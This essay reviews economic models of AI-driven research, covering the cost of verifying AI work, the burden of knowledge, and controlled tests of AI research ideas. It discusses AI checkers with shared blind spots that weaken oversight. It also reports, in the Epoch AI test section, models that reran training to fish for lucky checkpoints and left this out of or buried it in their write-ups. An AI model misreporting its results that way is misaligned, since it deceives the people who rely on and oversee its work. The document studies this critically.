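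In the baseline simulation, firms choose the greatest distance when AI does about 80 percent of research tasks. With stronger spillovers and less crowding, that peak comes at about 25 percent. Knowledge growth peaks later, at about 70 percent, because small innovations arrive more often. These parameters are illustrative, not estimated, and the reversal disappears when crowding is severe. If AI becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, more firms enter and they choose shorter distances, but overall growth is higher.

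Firms in the model are usually too cautious from society's point of view. A planner who kept the amount of research fixed would choose greater distances unless a single innovation added more than about 172 percent to the stock of knowledge. Extra laboratory capacity would not remove firms' incentive to be cautious, but Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer protection from competitors might encourage more radical work.

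Joshua Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in two models from 2025, as Bazzichi and colleagues summarize them. He treats AI as a tool for filling the gaps between known points. A limited or moderately capable tool makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to novel questions only when the tool is very capable. The two accounts could both be right, since Gans varies how capable the AI is, while Bazzichi and colleagues vary how many research tasks it does. If research narrows after laboratories adopt AI, that would be consistent with either a weak tool or strong competition.

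### The cost of checking

Agrawal's innovator never sells an untested molecule. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu consider what happens when firms use work that nobody has checked. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, AI agents take over a task when that costs less than a human wage. The two costs that matter are

cost to automate = E / (K × D) and cost to verify = w × t / S.

E is the task's complexity, K is computing power and D is the stock of public and private knowledge. In the cost to verify, w is the expert's wage, t is the delay before feedback and S is the expert's experience. Catalini, Hui and Wu use "verify" broadly, to include testing and oversight. A check is affordable if it costs less than B, the most anyone is willing to pay for it. This gives four kinds of task.

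| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

If an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience level of 5, checking software for a bug that shows up within six minutes costs 100 × 0.1 / 5 = $2. Checking a battery cell that needs 3,000 hours of charging and discharging costs 100 × 3,000 / 5 = $60,000. With a budget of $5,000 per check, and if AI can do both design jobs cheaply, the software falls in the Safe Industrial Zone and the battery in the Runaway Risk Zone. Checking the battery would be affordable only if the expert had 12 times as much experience at the same wage.

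Catalini, Hui and Wu explain the charge for waiting as the price of being responsible for an outcome while an error could still be hidden. This explanation fits a venture capitalist who waits years to learn whether an investment was wise. In a battery laboratory, however, nobody pays an expert to watch a cell for four months. Most of the cost of waiting is equipment, and the fixed price per test in the prioritized-search model describes it better. Experience also cannot make a cell charge faster, although an expert may be able to spot a failure early.

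The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to verify. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This gap can understate how many tasks AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to verify. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60 percent of tasks, people can afford to verify 50 percent, and 30 percent fall in both groups. The gap is 10 percentage points, but 30 percent of all tasks are cheap for AI to do and too expensive for anyone to verify. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* acknowledges this and identifies the larger figure as the real source of danger.

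### Will checking stay human?

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the gap to widen because computing power can grow quickly, while experience builds up slowly and fades without practice. In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at

S = (T + P) / d,

where T is the time people spend on routine work, P is the time they spend on simulated practice and d is the rate at which experience fades. If T is 0.5, P is 0.1 and d is 0.1, S is 6. If AI takes over most of the routine work and T drops to 0.1, S falls to 2 and every check costs three times as much. Junior staff no longer do the work that would have taught them to check it.

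The paper cites a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The figure is worrying for anyone who depends on apprenticeships, but it measures hiring, and a decline in people's ability to check work would take years to appear. The model treats experience inconsistently. In the main version, wages stay fixed and more experience makes checking cheaper. In an extension, wages rise faster than experience, so checking by more experienced experts is more expensive and, taken literally, losing experience would lower the cost. The two versions are consistent only if the first describes the economy's whole stock of experience and the second describes an individual expert's pay.

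A more basic problem is that the premise is partly true by definition. Catalini, Hui and Wu reclassify a check as execution once a machine can measure it, as with an automated software test. The remaining checks are the ones machines cannot do, so they take human time. They also point out that experts' corrections become training data, which helps AI take over the experts' work. If so, machines will take over some of the checking that humans do today, but the paper does not estimate how much will be left for humans.

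The paper makes an exception for realistic simulation. Simulated practice can bring a trainee up to the current frontier of a field but not beyond it, because the paper assumes that AI can automate any task a simulator can reproduce perfectly. The best simulators would therefore train people to check the work that least needs a human. Simulations of battery materials are still far from perfect. An imperfect simulator might still teach trainees well if they also see real tests and learn where the simulator is wrong.

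### Is unchecked work worthless?

Let L be the amount of work that AI agents do, s the share of it that people can affordably verify, and τ the agents' alignment, which runs from zero to one and measures how closely they follow human intentions. Only s × L counts as productive. The harm from the rest is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L.

X uses up resources that people could have consumed or invested. An example is software that passes every test but contains a serious security flaw. If 40 of 100 units of work are verifiable and alignment is 0.9, the economy gains 40 units of useful labour and suffers 6 units of harm. The other 54 units follow human intentions but don't count as useful labour, because people lacked the resources to check them.

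Unchecked work can still have value, so this cannot be right as a general rule. A molecule that binds to its target does so whether or not anyone has verified it, and correct software runs without a review. Checking is valuable because it prevents mistakes, so its value depends on how common and how costly those mistakes are. Suppose unchecked work is right 90 percent of the time and is worth 1 when it is right. If an error costs 1, using the work unchecked yields 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If an error costs 20, it yields 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. A firm could reasonably skip the check in the first case but not in the second, unless someone else paid for the damage.

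People can also learn something about an item without checking it. The paper itself predicts that experts will inspect samples, and a good sample provides evidence about the rest. Sampling works less well for rare disasters, which may not appear in the sample. The paper's pessimism is therefore more convincing for a small chance of serious harm than for ordinary errors.

### When AI checks AI

Firms will be tempted to replace expensive experts with cheap AI checkers. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 10 percent of its work and a checker misses one mistake in ten. If the checker's errors are independent of the system's, 1 percent of the work still contains a mistake after checking. If the checker has the same blind spots as the system, the figure remains 10 percent, and a firm that believes it is 1 percent may use the system for much riskier jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls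 this false confidence.

In the model, long-run alignment is

τ = M / (M + η × G),

where M is the human time spent on steering and checking, G is the measurability gap (if positive) and η is how quickly agents drift from people's intentions when nobody corrects them. AI checking multiplies η by a factor κ, which Catalini, Hui and Wu assume to be much larger than one. Their pessimism depends heavily on that assumption. Let M and η both be 0.1 and the gap 0.5, so that alignment is 0.67. If AI checkers halve the gap and κ is 10, alignment falls to 0.29. If κ is 1.5, it rises to 0.73. The break-even value is 2. If the checkers close the gap only on paper, any κ above one makes things worse.

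The paper does not estimate κ, which probably has no single value. A proof checker such as Lean is also a machine, but it applies fixed rules and does not reproduce a language model's typical mistakes. A second language model trained on much the same text is far more likely to share the first one's mistakes. Experiments on AI judges can measure how much those mistakes overlap.

### Where the models disagree

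| | What is scarce | What happens to an unchecked idea | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Money and time for tests | Nobody uses it | Better predictions, faster tests |
| Bazzichi and colleagues | Time before a rival takes over | The model has no checks | Longer protection from rivals |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Experienced people's time | Firms may use it anyway | Training, monitoring tools, liability for harm |

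The most important difference between these models is what happens to unchecked ideas. If they go unused, scarce evaluation only slows progress, by leaving good ideas untested. If firms use them anyway, measured output can keep growing while hidden errors accumulate, so fast growth would not show that evaluation was keeping up.

Each assumption suits some industries better than others. Batteries have to pass qualification, so a promising but untested material earns nothing, as in the prioritized-search model. A company can release software that no human has read, especially if a failure would mostly hurt its customers. Cheap automatic tests speed up software development, but they also make it easy to ship the errors they miss.

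## Historical data on researchers, teams and the burden of knowledge

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that experience grows scarce because people practise less once AI does the routine work. Expertise may have been getting scarcer for a much older reason, which the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the recipe model) named the burden of knowledge. This burden affects evaluation as well as invention, since people who judge new ideas need much the same training as people who propose them.

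### Study longer or know less

Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that inventors can respond to a growing burden of knowledge by studying for longer, or by mastering a smaller part of their field and relying on colleagues for the rest. The microprocessor is an example of the second response. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

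Jones pictures the knowledge behind a technology as a circle. Its depth D is the amount there is to learn, and each inventor masters a share b of it, at an educational cost of

E = (b × D)^ε,

where ε sets how steeply the cost rises. Making an idea work takes a team whose members cover the whole circle between them, so the smallest possible team has 1/b members, rounded up.

Suppose a field contains 20 units of knowledge and each inventor learns 10. Each covers half the field, so a team needs two people to cover all of it. If the field grows to 40 units and inventors study hard enough to learn 12.5, each covers 31 percent and a team needs four. Inventors in the larger field train for longer, but each covers a smaller share of it.

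The model predicts that inventors of the same generation all train for equally long, even though deeper fields have more to learn. People choose their field as well as their training, and fewer of them enter fields that are hard to learn. Less crowding raises the income of those who do, until every field pays equally well. Education costs a constant share of lifetime income in the model, so the length of training is also the same in every field. With the same training, inventors in deeper fields master a smaller share of the circle and work in bigger teams.

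For the whole economy, productivity grows at

g = (1 − σ) × n / (1 − χ + β × (δ − 1/ε)).

Here n is population growth, σ is the extent to which researchers duplicate each other's work, and χ is how much existing knowledge helps them. The last term is the burden, where β is how much breadth helps an inventor have ideas and δ is how quickly depth increases with productivity. If n is 1 percent and σ and χ are both 0.2, productivity grows 1 percent a year when the burden term is zero and 0.5 percent when it is 0.8.

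### Two million patents

Jones tested these predictions on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technology categories. To measure specialization, he recorded how often solo inventors switched between 414 finer categories from one patent to the next. They switched a little over half the time, and that rate fell by about 6 percent (about three percentage points) per decade.

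Age was harder to measure, because patents don't list dates of birth. Jones ran the names and zip codes of 224,152 inventors through a public-records website and got a unique match for 56,281. Among those who first appeared after 1985, aged between 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. This trend is based on 6,541 people, and they aren't a random sample. Only inventors who had not yet signed over their rights gave a zip code, and most patents belong to companies from the start. The trend still holds when Jones controls for who owned the patent.

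The comparison between fields also fits the model. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and amusement device patents averaged 1.41, but the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. The ages are probably similar partly because the averages include only people who first patented between 23 and 33. Jones measured depth of knowledge by counting all the earlier patents in the chain of citations behind each patent. Inventors whose patents had more of these predecessors worked in bigger teams and switched fields less, but were hardly any older.

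Each of these trends has other possible explanations. Cheaper communication could produce bigger teams, and a crowded job market could delay a first patent. Jones's best argument combines the trends. If inventors had no more to learn than before, extra education should have made them broader, but they became narrower. This seems to be convincing evidence that the burden of knowledge has grown, though it gives little indication of how much that burden has slowed growth.

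### Teams in science

Jones cites work by Stefan Wuchty and colleagues showing that co-authorship has increased in almost all fields of science, engineering and social science since the 1950s. *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (Hamermesh, 2025) finds that authors in three leading economics journals have become older since the 1960s, and that the number of authors per paper has risen. However, economists have also moved towards collecting their own data, which takes more people regardless of how much knowledge the field has accumulated.

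Mathematics is a cleaner case because it needs little equipment. *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics* (Brendel and Schweitzer, 2019) followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten top journals over 64 years, with years of birth added from public sources. Mathematicians became older at their first paper in these journals, and papers gained authors. Single-author papers also cited more references, which may reflect a greater burden of knowledge because a lone author has nobody to share the reading with. Tougher competition for space in top journals could still explain some of the rise in age.

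The best causal evidence comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly released a large body of mathematics that outsiders had not seen. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* compares subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet work was strong with those where it was weak. After 1990, teams grew more in the Soviet-rich subfields, whose researchers also cited more Soviet work and became more specialized. Email and changes in university hiring would have affected both groups. But the collapse may also have sent new collaborators abroad, so having more mathematics to learn may not explain all of the difference.

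Narrow expertise puts researchers at a disadvantage when they change subject. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones describes work by Hill and colleagues on what they call the pivot penalty. The further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers and patents have, and the penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. People judging work outside their field probably face a similar penalty, but these studies measured it only for people producing such work.

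### Eighteen times the researchers

Narrower researchers in bigger teams should each contribute less to growth. Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured that contribution for a range of industries, products and firms. They relied on an equation that the magazine Asterisk sets out in a reply, *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*:

productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

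The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years, growing about 41 percent a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If it took 1,000 researchers then, each contributed 0.041 percentage points of annual growth. With 18,000, each contributes 0.0023 points, which is 94 percent less.

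The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing total research spending by the cost of a skilled worker, not by counting people. A company that spends $1 billion when a skilled worker costs $100,000 therefore counts as having 10,000 researchers, even if half the money goes on machines. More expensive testing would lower measured research productivity just as scarcer ideas would, so the 18-fold rise is compatible with an evaluation bottleneck but is not evidence for one.

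Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether a fixed number of researchers should be expected to produce a fixed percentage of growth. After 40 years of doubling every two years, the next doubling adds about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first one did. Even with 18 times as many researchers, that increase is about 58,000 times as large per researcher. Percentage growth is still the right measure of whether steady effort can sustain exponential growth, but a poor measure of whether researchers have run out of improvements to make.

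### Patents that still pay

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on the patents of all US firms to split the path from research to growth into two steps. In the first step, firms turn research spending into patents. Patents per unit of research input have increased, and a 1 percent increase in research now raises patents by at least as large a percentage as it used to. In the second step, patents turn into growth, and the relationship between a firm's patenting and its labour productivity has stayed fairly steady. The growth that firms achieve apart from their patents has declined.

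Patents don't seem to bring less growth than they used to, which counts against the worry that they have become easier to get and contain less. The 2025 version of the paper also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting.

A harder problem is that comparing each firm's growth with its own patents misses the benefit its ideas bring to other firms. If new ideas had become less useful to other firms, or spread more slowly, the loss would appear as weaker growth in the part not linked to firms' own patents, which is where Fort and colleagues find the decline. Their result and the falling research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' data could therefore both be correct.

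The Economic Innovation Group lists demographic change, regulation and the slower spread of ideas from leading firms among the possible causes. It warns that millions of AI-generated ideas might not produce a boom if such obstacles remain. Adoption would then be the limit, and better evaluation alone would not remove it.

Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021), in *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, offer another way to reconcile Weitzman's endless supply of combinations with disappointing growth. They suppose that a product is only as good as its worst-made element. If the quality of each of M possible points of failure is a random number between zero and one, the worst of them averages 1/(M + 1). A watch whose N parts must each be right, and must fit with every other part, has

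M = N + N(N − 1)/2

points of failure. Ten parts give 55 and 20 parts give 210, so average quality drops from 1/56 of the maximum to 1/211. Doubling the number of parts lowers average quality unless a perfect 20-part watch is about 3.8 times as good as a perfect 10-part one.

Grouping 20 parts into five modules of four, which only have to fit together as whole modules, reduces the points of failure from 210 to 60. A simpler design can also help. Frank Whittle's 1940 jet engine had about 50 parts and produced 2,187 horsepower, while one modern propeller engine has 196 labelled parts in its patent and produces 600 horsepower.

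The model is a useful warning about recombination because each added ingredient creates more for someone to get right and check. The evidence for it is thin. The model predicts that firm sizes will become more unequal, and they did in three of the four sectors examined, but not in manufacturing, where we would most expect products like watches.

### More papers, fewer new classics

None of these studies examines what happens to evaluators when the number of ideas rises. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) comes closest. It uses 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to compare years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many.

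| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| New papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |

As electrical engineering grew from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1 percent of papers rose from 8.6 percent to 16.7 percent. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 44 percent to just over 20 percent.

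Chu and Evans propose two reasons. Overloaded readers stop weighing each paper on its merits and instead classify it by its relation to famous papers, which encourages authors to stay close to famous work. New ideas also compete for attention before any of them has had time to spread. They compare this to dropping sand on a pile. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when sand pours down quickly, many small slides interfere with each other.

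If that is right, a flood of AI-generated ideas could make it harder for readers to recognize good ideas they would otherwise have found. That would be worse than in the example of a research group that can test 50 ideas, where surplus proposals merely add nothing if the group picks at random.

Chu and Evans acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish this. A field may settle on its classics as it matures and attract more researchers because those classics are so productive, in which case the stable list would have caused the growth in papers. Their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* tests the effect of time. After controlling for year and field, a tenfold increase in papers is associated with a rise of 0.09 in the ranking correlation, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without those controls, the figures in the table imply a rise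 of about 0.25, so the controls remove well over half of the association.

Some of what remains could be a statistical effect of field size. Two papers with 20 and 22 citations a year will often swap ranks by chance, while two with 2,000 and 2,200 rarely will, so rankings should be steadier in large fields even if readers there behave the same way as readers in small ones. Rankings may also be stable because the most-cited papers are right.

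Comparing the same authors over time avoids some of these problems. In electrical engineering, the share of an author's citations going to the top 1 percent of papers was about two percentage points higher when the field was ten times larger. Researchers who trained when the field was small changed their citing habits too. This supports the idea that overload affects readers, but the effect is modest and comes from one field. A proper test would need a jump in papers unrelated to a field's maturity, which the surge of AI-assisted papers since 2023 may eventually provide.

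### When the proposer has read everything

In Benjamin Jones's model, breadth of knowledge helps inventors have ideas. He adds in a footnote that it may also help them judge which ideas are feasible and important. A person who combines two ideas usually knows something about both, and so can reject many bad combinations before anyone else sees them.

AI could separate the two abilities. Jones points out in his 2026 talk that language models have in effect read everything, so they can combine ingredients from fields that no single person has mastered. The people reading their proposals don't have that breadth. Suppose a scientist knows 5 percent of science well and an AI system draws its ingredients from all of science at random. The scientist would know both ingredients of a pair in one case out of 400, and all three ingredients of a triple in one out of 8,000. Real proposals would be less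 scattered, but a single reviewer would still often lack the knowledge to judge them. A panel of specialists could cover the gaps, but each idea would take up several people's time.

The burden of knowledge mainly affects judgment. A chemist can measure how well a new compound conducts ions without understanding why a machine suggested it. Where a test is inexpensive and conclusive, the evaluator's narrow expertise may hardly matter. Choosing which compound to make, or working out what a surprising result means, takes more knowledge. Historical data on people can't show how much of this burden AI systems escape. It may be less than their broad training suggests, because a system can be trained on a field's literature without being able to tell which claims hold up in practice.

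AI might also lighten the evaluator's burden. Jones wrote in 2008 that better teaching could in principle outpace the growth of knowledge, although human learning probably has physiological limits. In the 40-unit field above, a tutor that doubled what each person could learn, from 12.5 units to 25, would cut the smallest team from four people to two. The number would be back to four once the field had doubled in depth again, which would happen sooner if AI sped up research. But an evaluator seldom needs to master a second field. A chemist judging a proposal that borrows from biology often needs answers to only a few specific questions, which an AI system may be able to provide in an afternoon. Jones now expects research teams to shrink, other things equal, as AI provides expertise that would otherwise come from colleagues.

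As an economist, he can discuss quantum mechanics with ChatGPT and feel that he is learning, but he finds errors very hard to catch outside his own expertise. If the system that proposed an idea also explains it, the explanation may repeat the mistake that made the idea look good. Evaluators can partly protect themselves by going back to the original papers, rerunning a calculation, or asking a specialist about the one step they doubt. AI teaching will probably help most with questions that allow such checks, and less when the explanation leaves out something that only a specialist would notice was missing.

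## Controlled tests of AI-generated research ideas

In the earlier example, a research group with ten times as many ideas could have four times as many successes, assuming that the machine's ideas were as good as people's and that someone could pick out the better ones. The most careful tests of these assumptions come from AI research, where trying an idea takes a computer and a few weeks.

### Ideas judged on paper

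Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large blind comparison of human and AI research ideas, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked 49 natural language processing researchers for one idea each. The researchers had ten days and received $300, with a chance of a $1,000 bonus. The ideas had to be new ways of prompting a language model, on topics such as reducing bias or writing code, so that other people could later test them cheaply. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, supplied an idea on the same topic for each human idea.

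A language model rewrote all the proposals in a single style. In a small check, experts then did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from one to ten, and rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones. The AI ideas also seemed slightly less feasible, but the sample was too small to be sure.

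The AI system had an advantage because it wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic and submitted those it ranked highest, whereas each person submitted one idea. The comparison is a fair test of a system that generates and selects ideas, but the scores don't measure the quality of a typical AI idea. A researcher with an excellent idea also had good reason to keep it rather than sell it for $300.

Si and colleagues tested the ranking step separately. They rewrote papers submitted to a machine-learning conference as proposals, then gave the model pairs in which one paper had been accepted and the other rejected. It picked the accepted paper 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when one of the researchers chose 49 ideas from the AI system's pool by hand, only 17 matched the model's choices. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built a similar test in 2026 from 92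 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It measures how often models agree with experienced researchers' preferences. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those preferences 77 percent of the time. Agreement with people is a useful standard only if people can judge ideas from written proposals.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas written by humans or AI. They gave each researcher a random idea from that person's preferred topics without revealing its source. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work before writing a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers, also without knowing where the ideas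 came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. They finished below the human ideas on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. Treating the 181 reviews as independent makes the difference significant on most measures, but this is weak evidence because each project received four or five reviews. It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that the human ideas were better.

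Part of the explanation is that reviewers with no results to look at often assumed the method would work. One wrote that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once results existed, reviewers looked at performance, missing comparisons and computing costs, most of which they had hardly mentioned before. The AI system was also worse at keeping projects to a manageable size. Six of its proposals relied on people, such as native speakers, to judge the outputs, and the researchers replaced these judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects does not change the result.

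The AI system's selection step may also have contributed. A ranker that picks the most appealing of many proposals tends to pick some that look better than they are.

Reviewers' scores for the proposals were mostly weak predictors of scores after execution, and the AI proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to turn out less exciting. Better picking raised the research group's success rate from one in 20 to one in five, but reviewers like these might do little better than chance at picking AI proposals by reading them. Executing 43 ideas gave a more reliable answer but took about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

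The study covers only one kind of idea from one old model, so it can't show how current models' ideas would fare or whether experts in a more mature field would judge proposals better.

### How many different ideas are in 4,000?

The AI system in the 2024 study also repeated itself. Si and colleagues converted each of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then discarded any that were too similar to another. Only about 200 ideas, or 5 percent, remained, even though the instructions had listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them.

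Counting proposals would therefore have overstated the supply of ideas by a factor of 20. At that rate, the research group's thousand AI proposals would contain 50 different ideas, fewer than the 100 it used to come up with unaided. The real number would probably be higher, because a smaller pool has a smaller share of repeats. Near-duplicates also matter for the growth models that treat each recipe as an independent draw. If productivity has an exponential tail, the best of 4,000 independent recipes has a productivity of about 8.3, compared with about 5.3 for the best of 200.

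The 5 percent figure depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, a threshold the researchers set by looking at examples. They also had no pool of 4,000 human proposals to compare it with, and people working on the same narrow topic repeat each other too.

The novelty scores could be high despite this repetition because each reviewer saw only a few ideas. An idea can be new to a reviewer even if the model has already proposed it 20 times. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in human-written papers.

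Less variety might even make recombination easier. Ghafouri (2025) argues in *The Variance Paradox* that AI tools describe ideas from different fields in the same standard terms, which helps people combine them. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will fall at first and that new combinations will then increase, but only if people actively select and rework what the tools produce. The argument is plausible, but Ghafouri does not test it experimentally, and the predicted increase depends on human judgment, which may be the scarce input.

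### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers testing newer models have often let the models direct the experiments as well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight AI research problems, each with a score to improve. They keep these problems secret but published a similar one that they didn't use. The task is to choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a messy pool of text ten times as large, in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them predicts good text as accurately as possible.

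The AI model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results. The same separate coding agent writes and executes the programs in every run, so the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run gets up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end processor.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts from organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read the relevant literature first. The experts directed the same coding agent under the same limits, but designed their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

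Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It probably did better than the best expert attempts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Those attempts were the best among the few people who tried each problem, not among all 24. If an expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a certain score, a model 2.3 times as efficient would need a little over 17. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an average expert run, including the expert's pay.

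Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models, meaning how fast they reach a given score, has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Speed alone is valuable to a laboratory short of processors, because doubling efficiency is as useful as doubling the speed of its processors.

Part of this skill is predicting an experiment's result before running it, since a test is unnecessary if a model can reliably predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Assuming that each experiment would score the same as the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Random variation makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The models' average error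 was about halfway between these two figures.

Extra thinking may also replace some tests. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, it was 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53 percent more. The interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may be no true gain in efficiency.

Most of the better results were recombinations. An AI model with web access compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. Most submissions from runs with less than half the experts' efficiency adjusted a standard recipe, while most from the more efficient runs combined published components in a way not found in the literature. A few altered a component, and none introduced a wholly new one. None of the experts' submissions did either; 72 percent combined components, 20 percent adjusted a recipe and 8 percent altered a component. Forty hours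 on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent a new component.

### Inventing a new method

The research group Epoch AI ran a test that allowed far more computing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test of whether AI agents could match a recent human invention that they had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 processor-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

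On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. But the method slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average without any real improvement. A larger pool of recipes yields a better best recipe for the same reason, but the differences between these reruns are pure noise. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning versions of the model saved during training. It mentioned them only in passing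 in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which takes away much of the benefit of using it.

Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published technique. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement the technique but dropped it after several of its own experiments gave negative results. Coming up with a good idea was therefore not the only obstacle, since the technique Fable 5.1 dropped does work.

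The comparison covered only one technique, which was a published success. Epoch AI compared the agents with the original paper rather than with people given the same budget, many of whom would presumably also have failed to find anything as good.

### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' answers. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on AI use and extra money for processors.

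The authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' initial ideas were reasonable, and both authors said the hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents also managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they misinterpreted the results. They tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results and then presented the failures as findings. One author called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed.

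The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The AI reviewer they could ask for criticism never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, they did not inflate their results, and they dropped several attractive claims that their experiments did not support.

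Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders may have been harsh because they knew they were reading AI work on questions they had already answered in their own way. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, produced nearly all the same failures.

### Why the results seem to clash

Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed the other two tests, which may explain some of the difference but can't explain all of it. Opus 4.8, the model behind both rejected papers, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, so it chose experiments almost as efficiently as the best experts, although that estimate is also uncertain.

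The tasks differed more than the models did. In TasteVal, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, and scoring an attempt usually took less than ten minutes. A model that is poor at judging its own results can do well under those conditions because it can rely largely on the score. Jaffe and Sherburn still noticed the weakness. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. This mistake does little harm when the score is precise, but in Epoch AI's test, chance variation was large enough to make a useless method look like progress. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

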